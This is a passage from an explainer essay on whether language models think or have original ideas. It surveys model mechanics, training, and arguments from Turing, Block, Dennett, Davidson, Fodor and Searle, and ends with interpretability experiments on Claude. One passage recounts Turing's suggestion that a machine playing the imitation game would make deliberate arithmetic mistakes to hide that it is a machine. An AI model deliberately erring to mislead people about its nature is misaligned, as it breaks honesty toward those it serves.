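# Can a language model think or have original ideas?

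## What is being asked when people ask whether a language model thinks?

A language model (often LLM, for "large language model") is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and writes by choosing among them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. People who use these chatbots often say that the program is thinking or had a good idea, and philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, asked in 1950 whether machines can think. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) draw from Turing the lesson that nobody should assume a machine cannot think merely because it is a machine. That lesson doesn't settle whether language models think. The answer depends largely on which part of the model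 the speaker has in mind and what the speaker would count as thinking.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words and need not match units of meaning. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of a common tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model receives the numbers 359, 71 and 66291, never the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues use this to explain why chatbots notoriously miscount the r's in "strawberry". The word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with poor reasoning.

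Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "She put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" a probability of 0.7, "table" 0.2 and "moon" 0.001, and spread the remaining 0.099 over everything else. The probability of a whole text is the product of such steps:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is the text, xₜ is its token at position t, and the bar means "given". If the model gives a full stop a probability of 0.5 after "stove", then the continuation "stove." has a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

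The computation happens in a type of neural network called a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, where an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier.

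To write, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can always take the most likely token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. In the kettle sentence, "stove" is 3.5 times as likely as "table". A temperature of 0.5 raises that ratio to about 12, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to less than 2. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that critics who call a model "the average of the internet" confuse the distribution it has learned with the samples produced under one setting. Lin says bland prose usually reflects a company's choices about its product.

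### How developers train a model

Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. It begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. It is about 0.36 if the kettle sentence continues with "stove" and about 6.9 if it continues with "moon". The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty. Predicting the next token involves many different tasks. As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is arithmetic, and completing a syllogism about Socrates is logic. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add five more questions, since its training text contains both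 patterns.

Many developers now add a further stage, midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA does it. The training data is mostly real software projects and their histories, but a tenth of it is records of AI agents at work, some generated by earlier models. From those records, the network learns to predict only the agent's actions, not the tools' replies. With 500 billion tokens of midtraining, one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose from 60.7% to 64.5%. So even before the later stages of training begin, it is only roughly true that recent models learned to predict what people write.

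Fine-tuning then makes the model useful to talk to. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on human feedback. People choose the better of two responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the language model towards responses that the second network scores highly. Lin stresses that fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

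The reward can also come from a check that needs no human opinion, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes this as the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, which developed elaborate written reasoning from rewards for correct and properly formatted answers. Because this kind of reward does not measure resemblance to human writing, a model can earn it with a method that appears nowhere in its training text, although the model still works by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens.

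Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Users first got models to produce it by showing worked examples or by adding "let's think step by step" to a question; reasoning models produce it because their training rewarded it. It can help because every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model can write down a partial result and use it later. The text may not deserve to be called reasoning. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, put "reasoning" in quotation marks and say that the model is, more correctly, predicting what is likely to follow a prompt and some "thinking" keywords.

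An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop with tools. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's description, the program starts each pass by giving the model the user's request, the latest observation and a summary of earlier passes. The model writes some reasoning and then an action in code, such as a web search or a calculation. The program runs the code and gives the model the result as the next observation. When the model's output contains no action, the program returns that output to the user as the answer.

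### Five things called a language model

People use "language model" for almost any of this machinery. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, counts at least five things that go by the name:

1. the base model, straight from pretraining;
2. the chat model, after fine-tuning;
3. the agent, which adds tools and a loop;
4. the model or agent together with the people who work with it;
5. the product that a company sells, which may combine several of these.

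Gilestro, a neurobiologist, thinks that blanket denials of machine intelligence are no longer defensible. He makes the strongest claims for the last three, weaker ones for the chat model and hardly any for the base model. A sceptic thinking of the base model and an enthusiast thinking of the agent may both be right.

Whether a language model can learn from a conversation depends on what "language model" refers to. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use, so they don't learn, but a product can learn by storing notes about the user and adding them to the next prompt. Ability also depends on whether the term covers the model alone or the model with its tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that gave a model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

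Adding people to a model does not always improve the result. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin also cites, doctors with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so judging the model by the team's score would have underrated it. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

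The opposite mistake is to credit the model with everything the team achieved, which is easy to do with the most famous result of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's model, and quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Landymore (2026) reports that the organisations that confirmed the proof called it Alpöge's and congratulated him, but the article's headline, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits the AI. The proof is clearly an achievement of the pair, but deciding how much of it belongs to the model requires further evidence about who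 did what.

The choice of unit also affects which mental words fit. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) finds it misleading to speak of a bare model's beliefs, because the model only turns a sequence of tokens into a probability distribution and does nothing until a larger system runs it. A chatbot does behave, but it cannot look inside a pot and report whether there is water in it, and Shanahan regards that kind of checking as the original setting for the word "belief". The word needs fewer caveats as the system gains a camera, tools or a robot body.

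The question is ambiguous even for a single chat model, because a company runs many copies of the model at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has argued that a conversation of ten exchanges might pass through ten copies in ten data centres, and that the companion who seems present throughout is therefore an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the character a user talks to arises in the conversation itself and can survive a change of machine. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties what we talk to to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. The distinction matters because thinking takes time, so whatever moves from one thought to another has to last long enough to have both.

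### Two claims and four words

People often claim both that models cannot think and that they cannot have original ideas. Lin quotes a policy of the publisher Sage and the Association for Psychological Science, current in April 2026, that describes language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Yet Sage's undated *Assistive and Generative AI Guidelines for Authors* lists "fresh ideas" among the things such tools can give a writer. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since an idea can be new to the writer but already known to others. Still, the policy combines the claim about thinking with the claim about originality, and either could be true without the other.

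A process can produce new and valuable things without thinking. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of nature, whose shells and landscapes people find novel, surprising and valuable although no agent made them. Thinking can also produce nothing new, as when a student thinks through every line of a page of algebra and arrives only at what is already in the textbook. An original result is therefore evidence that a model thinks only if we add a premise, for instance that nothing could reach such a result without thought. Concluding that a model has no original ideas because it does not think requires the premise that an idea is original only if somebody thought of it. People hold both premises, but each has to be argued for.

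People also switch between "thinking" and related terms, such as "intelligence", "understanding" and "consciousness", without saying so. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes thinking as having thoughts and moving between them, as when someone goes from the belief that it rained to the belief that the ground is wet. Gilestro's working definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. Understanding is a grasp of what things mean and how they depend on one another. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as the feeling of being in pain, and a thermostat presumably has none.

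These are first approximations, and Keller and Eisenmann note that "understanding", "thinking" and "consciousness" have no rigorous, universally accepted definitions. They are still enough to show that something can have one of the four without having all of them. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking can be entirely nonconscious. Gilestro observes that one might call a corporation intelligent without supposing that it feels anything, and that a sceptic may accept that a model solves problems but deny that it understands. Consciousness matters to the dispute only when a definition requires it. Franceschelli and Musolesi's stricter definition of creativity does, because it requires a creator to act intentionally, and they hold that an intention must be something its owner could, at least in principle, consciously think.

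### Inflationists and deflationists

Grzankowski and colleagues call the two camps inflationists and deflationists. Inflationists hold that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are accurate or appropriate, which deflationists deny. A single justified attribution is enough to make inflationism true, so an inflationist may believe that a model knows some geography but feels nothing. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a modest inflationism. They would allow that models have knowledge, beliefs and desires, on undemanding accounts of what those are, but they urge much more caution about conscious experience.

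Few writers belong wholly to one camp, and most argue about one mental capacity at a time. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs, desires and intentions in the model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, a deflationary paper, argues that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions for their outputs to have meaning, though it allows that readers may gain knowledge from what models write. Someone could accept that argument and still think that models reason well about chess.

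Some of these disagreements are about facts. For example, experiments can provide evidence about whether a model answering a two-step question works out the intermediate step or retrieves a stored answer. Other disagreements are about how to use words. Shanahan has explained that "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" was shorthand for a remark about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Someone who uses the word more loosely could accept everything Shanahan says about how LLMs work and still say that they have beliefs.

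People can also disagree even when the facts and the words are clear. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on that proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve "proof" for something that people can share, follow and gain insight from, which the AI's proofs so far are not. Both sides can agree that the computer check succeeded. They could even agree to use one word for an argument that a machine has verified and another for an argument that a person can learn from. They would still disagree about which kind of argument mathematicians should value.

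## What can it mean to say that something thinks?

Gottlieb and colleagues describe thinking as having thoughts and moving between them, which leaves open what it takes to have a thought. Philosophers have given four main kinds of answer. Behavioural definitions are based only on what a thing does or could do. Interpretationist definitions require that we can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Representational definitions require internal states that stand for things and lead to one another by inference. The most demanding definitions require thoughts that are conscious, or that mean something to the thinker, not just to an onlooker. A language model could satisfy one of these definitions and fail another.

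### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game, because he thought that defining its terms by ordinary usage would turn it into an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator in a separate room uses typed answers to work out which of two people is a man and which is a woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, so the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine, as in most modern descriptions of the test.

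Typing keeps looks and voice out of the contest, and the questions can be about almost anything. In one of Turing's examples, the questioner asks the player to add 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the player answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing may have intended the mistake, since he says later that a machine built for the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified by its perfect accuracy.

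Turing treats success in the game as enough for thinking but doesn't require it. A man who pretended to be a machine would fail because he is slow at sums, and a machine might likewise fail while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what a person does. Turing calls this objection to the game very strong, but he answers that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well.

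The best argument for Turing's imitation game is that we use much the same evidence to judge whether other people think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on the strictest version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks is to be that machine or person. To avoid arguing endlessly, he said, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

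An oral examination is a version of the imitation game with one player, and examiners already use it to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines questioning a machine that has produced the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Asked about "a winter's day", which would scan, it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thinks Jefferson would not call a machine that could keep this up "an easy contrivance".

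This is a good argument against demanding more proof from a machine than from a stranger, but it doesn't show that the evidence is reliable in either case. The result also depends a lot on who asks the questions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that the Turing test is really many similar tests, and that we should ask whether a system consistently passes many of them before many judges. He takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett a contrast between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer at face value has in effect passed it, while an expert looking for weaknesses may fail the same chatbot.

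### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block objects to making a definition of intelligence depend on a judge, because people may fall for a mindless program or reject an intelligent one whose style is odd. Before attacking the definition, Block improves it to say that a thing has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" covers people who can't answer because they are paralyzed and people who are playing dumb. Block also grants, for the sake of argument, that one could define "sensible" without mentioning minds.

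Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they write what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can answer anything sensibly for an hour.

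Block's reason is that the intelligence belongs to the programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we learn his method. Block allows that a machine could be intelligent in its own right if its makers had equipped it with general ways of learning and solving problems.

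The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. With only ten possible remarks at each turn, a three-turn conversation needs 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies, and a ten-turn conversation needs more than 11 billion. For English, Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe.

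Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The improved definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. In an earlier paper, Block and Fodor make the related point that people generally hold behaviourism as a thesis about meaning. Gilestro argues that any system someone could actually build, and that passed a rigorous enough test, must be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. Both can be right, because Block's machine refutes the definition but the test still provides useful evidence, since a giant table is not a plausible explanation of wide-ranging success in our universe.

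The behavioural definition could be amended to require sensible answers without an impossible amount of storage or search. Block considers this amendment and points out that it sets a condition on how the machine works inside, so the definition would no longer be purely behavioural. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. A thinker could still process information differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology turned out to work quite differently from ours. His argument rules out one kind of processing, and he admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that intelligence requires instead.

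A language model would meet the behavioural definition only if it could respond sensibly to whatever anyone typed, including questions designed to trip it up. Someone who accepts Block's correction would also want to know that it wasn't retrieving ready-made answers. Ruling out a complete table of answers isn't enough, because Block suggests that a modest stock of stored conversations and some tricks might do as well as the average person, who gets bored and stops paying attention.

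### Beliefs and desires that predict behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, focuses more on how we make sense of what a thing does than on what it says in a test. We can predict an alarm clock from the physics of its parts or, much more easily, from what its maker designed it to do. Neither method is much use with people, so we adopt what Dennett calls the intentional stance. We treat a person as a rational agent, work out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, and predict that they will act on those beliefs to get what they want. According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably and extensively predict this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

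Dennett's best argument that belief is more than an observer's interpretation uses Martian physicists, whom he borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials to order 500 shares. But unless they also see him as wanting to buy shares, they miss that thousands of other movements would have had the same effect on the market.

In another of Dennett's cases, a woman says on the telephone that her husband is coming home with his boss and should pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian must calculate the car's whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision. The human can predict this with far less information because the pattern is real.

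Lewis (1974) asks, more abstractly, what a man called Karl believes and wants, and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Lewis's constraints on the answer include charity (Karl should believe and want what we would in his place) and rationality (his beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour). Charity is hard to apply to a language model because it's hard to say what we would believe if we had learned about the world mainly through text. Even for a human being, more than one interpretation may fit. Dennett accepts that there is then no fact about which one is right, but thinks this hardly matters in practice for anything as complicated as a person.

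Donald Davidson sets a stricter condition. According to Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, he argued that a creature has beliefs and similar attitudes if and only if it can speak a language and interpret other speakers. On the usual reading, this means that dogs don't think, but Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as claiming only that we could never confirm that they do. Language models obviously produce language, but it is less clear whether they interpret anybody, because Davidson also held that a creature's thoughts have definite content only if it interacts with another creature and with things they both respond to.

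Defining belief by prediction seems to count too many things as believers. Dennett considers the lectern in his lecture room. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it wouldn't move and made up the beliefs to fit. A thermostat is harder to exclude. Dennett is willing to say that it believes the room is too cold, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, treats that kind of remark as a refutation of the theory behind it. He says the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

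Dennett answers that the thermostat's "belief" amounts to very little, since the same device connected to a water tank would have a state about the water level instead. But suppose it could also see people shivering, hear complaints, use geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. With each addition, its internal states could serve fewer other purposes, until it becomes natural to say that they are about heat in this room. Extensive, reliable prediction therefore constrains what can be inside a system. It still doesn't exclude Block's lookup machine, whose conversation we could predict well by treating it as Aunt Bertha. An interpretationist must either accept the machine as a thinker or require something more than prediction.

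van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply a view like Dennett's to language models. They regard understanding as something we attribute to one another because doing so spares us the mechanical details and lets us predict behaviour. They ask when it would be reasonable to do the same for a model. At a minimum, the beliefs we ascribe should predict its behaviour in situations we haven't seen, without our having to revise them after every surprise. Grzankowski and colleagues would let apparent signs of a mind count until something defeats them. They give the example of a pupil who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but only at chance level on everyone else's. We would start to suspect that she had memorised the answers.

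### Representations that drive inference

Representational definitions directly specify what the lookup machine lacks. In the view that Jerry Fodor made famous, to believe that it rained is to have an internal representation that means *it rained* and functions as a belief. On this view, thinking is a causal process in which one representation leads to another because of what they mean. For example, the representation that it rained combines with the representation that rain wets the ground to produce the belief that the ground is wet. A representation of drought instead of rain would have led to a different belief.

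Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defends an account of meaning designed for cognitive science. On this account, much of a representation's meaning comes from its role in reasoning, perception and action. This fits the idea of intelligence Block discusses in his paper on the lookup machine, on which being intelligent means having beliefs, desires and other such states that change in the right ways in response to one another and to the senses.

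This approach is attractive mainly because it explains why someone who can think one thought can usually think related ones. Someone who can think that Ana trusts Ben can normally also think that Ben trusts Ana, because both thoughts use the same parts in a different order. A table of replies would need a separate entry for each. The approach also explains how a person can reason to a conclusion that she never says or acts on.

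Block's counterexample is a body that looks and acts like a person but is run by a crowd of tiny people. Each does one small job, and together they reproduce the causal organisation of a human mind. If having the right causal roles is enough for a mind, this body has one. Some philosophers accept that, and say that if a close friend turned out to be like this inside, they wouldn't conclude that he had been unintelligent all along. Block has doubts, and I think the example is much more convincing for some mental states than others. It's hard to believe that the crowd as a whole is in pain, but much easier to believe that it is working out a chess move.

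A language model would meet a representational definition of thinking if it had internal states that stood for the things under discussion and if those states caused its next steps because of what they stood for. Its written reasoning isn't enough to show whether it does, since a model might write down a step that plays no part in producing its answer. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internal states, and experiments that do this are more relevant to this definition than to any other.

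### The Chinese Room

Searle argues that even the right internal processing would not be enough. His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp, and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could also answer such questions.

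Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols by shape alone and choosing which symbols to pass out in response. He doesn't know that the batches are background information, a story and questions about the story, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands the English and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. In following the rules, he does everything a computer would do if it ran them as a program. Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the form of symbols, and form doesn't supply meaning.

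The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by supposing that he memorises everything and does the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. He also considers the suggestion that a second subsystem inside him does. He replies that his English-speaking side knows the story is about hamburgers, whereas the supposed Chinese side knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if taking in and giving out information were enough, we might have to credit his stomach with understanding.

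Dennett objected in The New York Review of Books that Searle had misunderstood the systems reply. Searle had written to him that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of a man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody had claimed they did, and that the reply was about the whole system, running a program far more sophisticated than any yet written.

The memorised version also has a gap. Searle concludes that no part of him understands Chinese because he doesn't understand it himself. This kind of inference doesn't hold in general, since a man doesn't weigh 300 grams but his heart may. It might hold for understanding, but that needs an argument.

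Gilestro argues that a component's failure to understand can't show that the whole fails to understand. Broca's area, a brain region involved in grammar, doesn't understand language on its own, and neither does any other region, yet people understand language. This is a good answer to the original story, but a weaker one to the version in which the man has become the whole system. It also doesn't show that the room understands. Searle agrees that whole brains understand, but attributes this to their biology.

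Other critics propose changing the machine. Some would put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, and Searle replies that he could still be inside, manipulating symbols that come from a camera. Others would have the program simulate each neuron of a Chinese speaker, and Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and himself with a man turning the taps. This second case matters for language models because it means that Searle's argument, if it works at all, works against neural networks as well as rule-based programs like Schank's.

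Turing argued that we know about other people's minds only from how they behave. Searle objects that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He agrees that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would rightly assume it had a mind, but thinks we should drop that assumption once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

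The Chinese Room shows that a person can carry out a program for answering questions in Chinese without learning any Chinese. It shows that no program can ever produce understanding only if we also assume that meaning can't arise from the organisation of the whole process, and defenders of representational definitions think it can. Searle himself accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines, and he says that a Martian made of quite different stuff might think too. In his view, a language model would think only if the hardware running it had causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and those powers would not come from the program.

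Unlike Searle's argument, which is about meaning, Jefferson's complaint was about feeling. Gilestro uses Block's later distinction between two senses of "conscious". Information is access conscious if a system can use it for reasoning, reporting and controlling what it does. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience feels like. A definition of thinking that required only access consciousness would be close to a representational one. If it required phenomenal consciousness, as Jefferson seems to, a model would have to have experiences in order to think. This fits the strong impression that thinking hard about a problem feels like something. But people also solve problems without being aware of doing so, as when the answer to a crossword clue comes to them while they are washing up. Anyone who calls that thinking can't require every thought to be conscious.

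### How finely should we define a mental state?

Whichever kind of definition we use, we have to decide how much of the human case to include. Take a woman who believes that a bridge is safe. She says so if asked, drives across it, infers that her children can cross it too, and changes her mind when an engineer shows her a crack. She probably also feels uneasy when she sees the crack, and looks for a reason to ignore it. An agent built on a language model might have beliefs if believing means only saying, acting, inferring and revising, but if believing also requires the unease, an agent that feels nothing has no beliefs, even if it does everything else she does.

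A definition of thinking that is too coarse ascribes mental properties to things that don't have them, which Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* calls liberalism. One that is too fine is chauvinistic, because it denies mental properties to things that do have them, such as Block's intelligent Martians. When Searle denies that a thermostat has beliefs, he points out that real beliefs can be nervous, anxious, dogmatic or superstitious. A definition that required this capacity would exclude a calm Martian who weighed all the evidence correctly.

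How much detail we need depends on what we are using the word "belief" for. If we want to predict how voters will react to a scandal, we should include the discomfort of facing contrary evidence, since it may make them dismiss the evidence. We can leave it out when finding out whether a system used a premise to reach a conclusion. One reason not to require discomfort for belief in general is that some people take contrary evidence calmly, and nobody says that they have no beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues similarly argue that we can say a dog wants its dinner without supposing that its desire is exactly like ours. We should choose the level of detail before looking at the model and apply the same standard to people.

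Van Dijk and colleagues describe the capacity for thought as a continuum, so we don't have to draw a single line between what thinks and what doesn't. They point out that someone may excel at logic and be a horrible composer. They would also like tests to report more than pass or fail. If a model gives a wrong answer with 51% confidence, we learn more from the percentage than from the mistake.

### One puzzle under all four definitions

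In one kind of puzzle, everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In a small version, Ana says that Ben and Cal are of the same type, Ben says that Ana is a knave, and Cal says that Ben is a knight. If Ana is a knave, then Ben told the truth and is a knight. Ana lied, so Cal is not the same type as Ben and must be a knave. But Cal truthfully said that Ben is a knight, which a knave cannot do. So Ana is a knight, and Ben and Cal are knaves. Suppose a language model is given a new version with a dozen islanders, and it fills two pages with assumptions, contradictions and fresh starts before reaching the correct answer.

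One correct answer doesn't tell us much about a model's capacities, so an examiner would follow it up. For example, the examiner could change Cal's statement in the small puzzle to "Ben is a knave". Ana is then a knave and Ben a knight, the reverse of before, while Cal is still a knave. A model that had merely memorised the first solution would probably get this wrong. An interpretationist can use the same change to test a prediction. If the model believes the revised premises and wants a consistent answer, it should switch its conclusions about Ana and Ben and keep its conclusion about Cal.

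Under a representational definition, whether the model was thinking also depends on what produced the switch. The model needs states that stand for Ben's being a knave, and altering those states should alter whatever follows from them. Whether it *believed* its first assumption about Ana depends on how detailed our comparison with human belief is, because it may have dropped the assumption as soon as it found a contradiction, without the reluctance a person might feel. The two pages can't show whether the model is conscious, since a process could produce them with or without experience.

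| What thinking requires | The model thought about the puzzle if… | It did not if… |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving as a thinker does (Turing) | it handles follow-up questions and changed puzzles as well as a person would | failure would not settle it, since the game is not a requirement |
| Sensible behaviour that isn't lookup (Block's correction) | it can do all that and reaches its answers by sufficiently rich processing, which Block doesn't define | it retrieved a stored solution |
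| Beliefs and desires that predict behaviour (Dennett) | ascribing them reliably predicts what it does on this and other new tasks | they fit only after the event |
| Speaking and interpreting a language (Davidson) | it can also interpret other speakers | it only produces sentences that others interpret |
| Representations that drive inference (Fodor, Block) | internal states stood for the islanders' types and led to the answer because of what they stood for | no such states led to the answer, however good the two pages look |
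| The same, with human-like discomfort at contrary evidence | it also felt some discomfort when an assumption failed | it gave up the assumption without feeling anything |
| Meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter (Searle) | its hardware has causal powers equivalent to a brain's and they produced the understanding | its running the program is all there is to its understanding |
| Conscious experience (Jefferson) | solving the puzzle felt like something to it | it felt like nothing |

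## What do experiments show about how language models reach their answers?

A model might solve a knights-and-knaves puzzle by recalling a similar one, by working out who must be lying, or by doing some of both. The answer alone rarely shows which method it used. Researchers therefore examine and alter the model's internal workings, or make a task gradually harder and study where the answers go wrong. Experiments inside models have mostly supported the view that models sometimes reason, while tests with increasingly hard puzzles have produced the best-known arguments against it.

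### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

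To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features". Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. The researchers then traced how the features affected one another as the model produced its answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together these raised the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also raised it directly, without going through Texas, so the model was partly reasoning and partly relying on an association.

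This tracing describes the imitation, which may differ from the original model. A feature can also be active without affecting the answer, just as someone who hears "Dallas" may picture a cowboy hat without using it to work out the capital. The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

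In the most telling intervention, researchers recorded the California features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland, and put them in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain this, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The result is close to what a representational definition of thinking requires, because replacing an internal state that stands for Texas with one that stands for California changed the answer to match. Searle could accept all of this and still deny that the states mean anything to the model.

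The model can also recombine such parts. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features in all three languages. The researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot". This resembles how a person who can think that Ana trusts Ben can also think that Ben trusts Ana.

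These interventions leave some doubts. The synonym experiment required setting features to about six times their natural strength. The technique also guarantees some of the predicted changes inside the model, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in its output. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their examples from the successes. The experiments therefore show that the model sometimes infers in two steps, but not how often. Gilestro argues that findings like these, together with what models can do, are incompatible with the view that models merely mimic, though he grants that harder questions about understanding remain open.

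### Planning a rhyme

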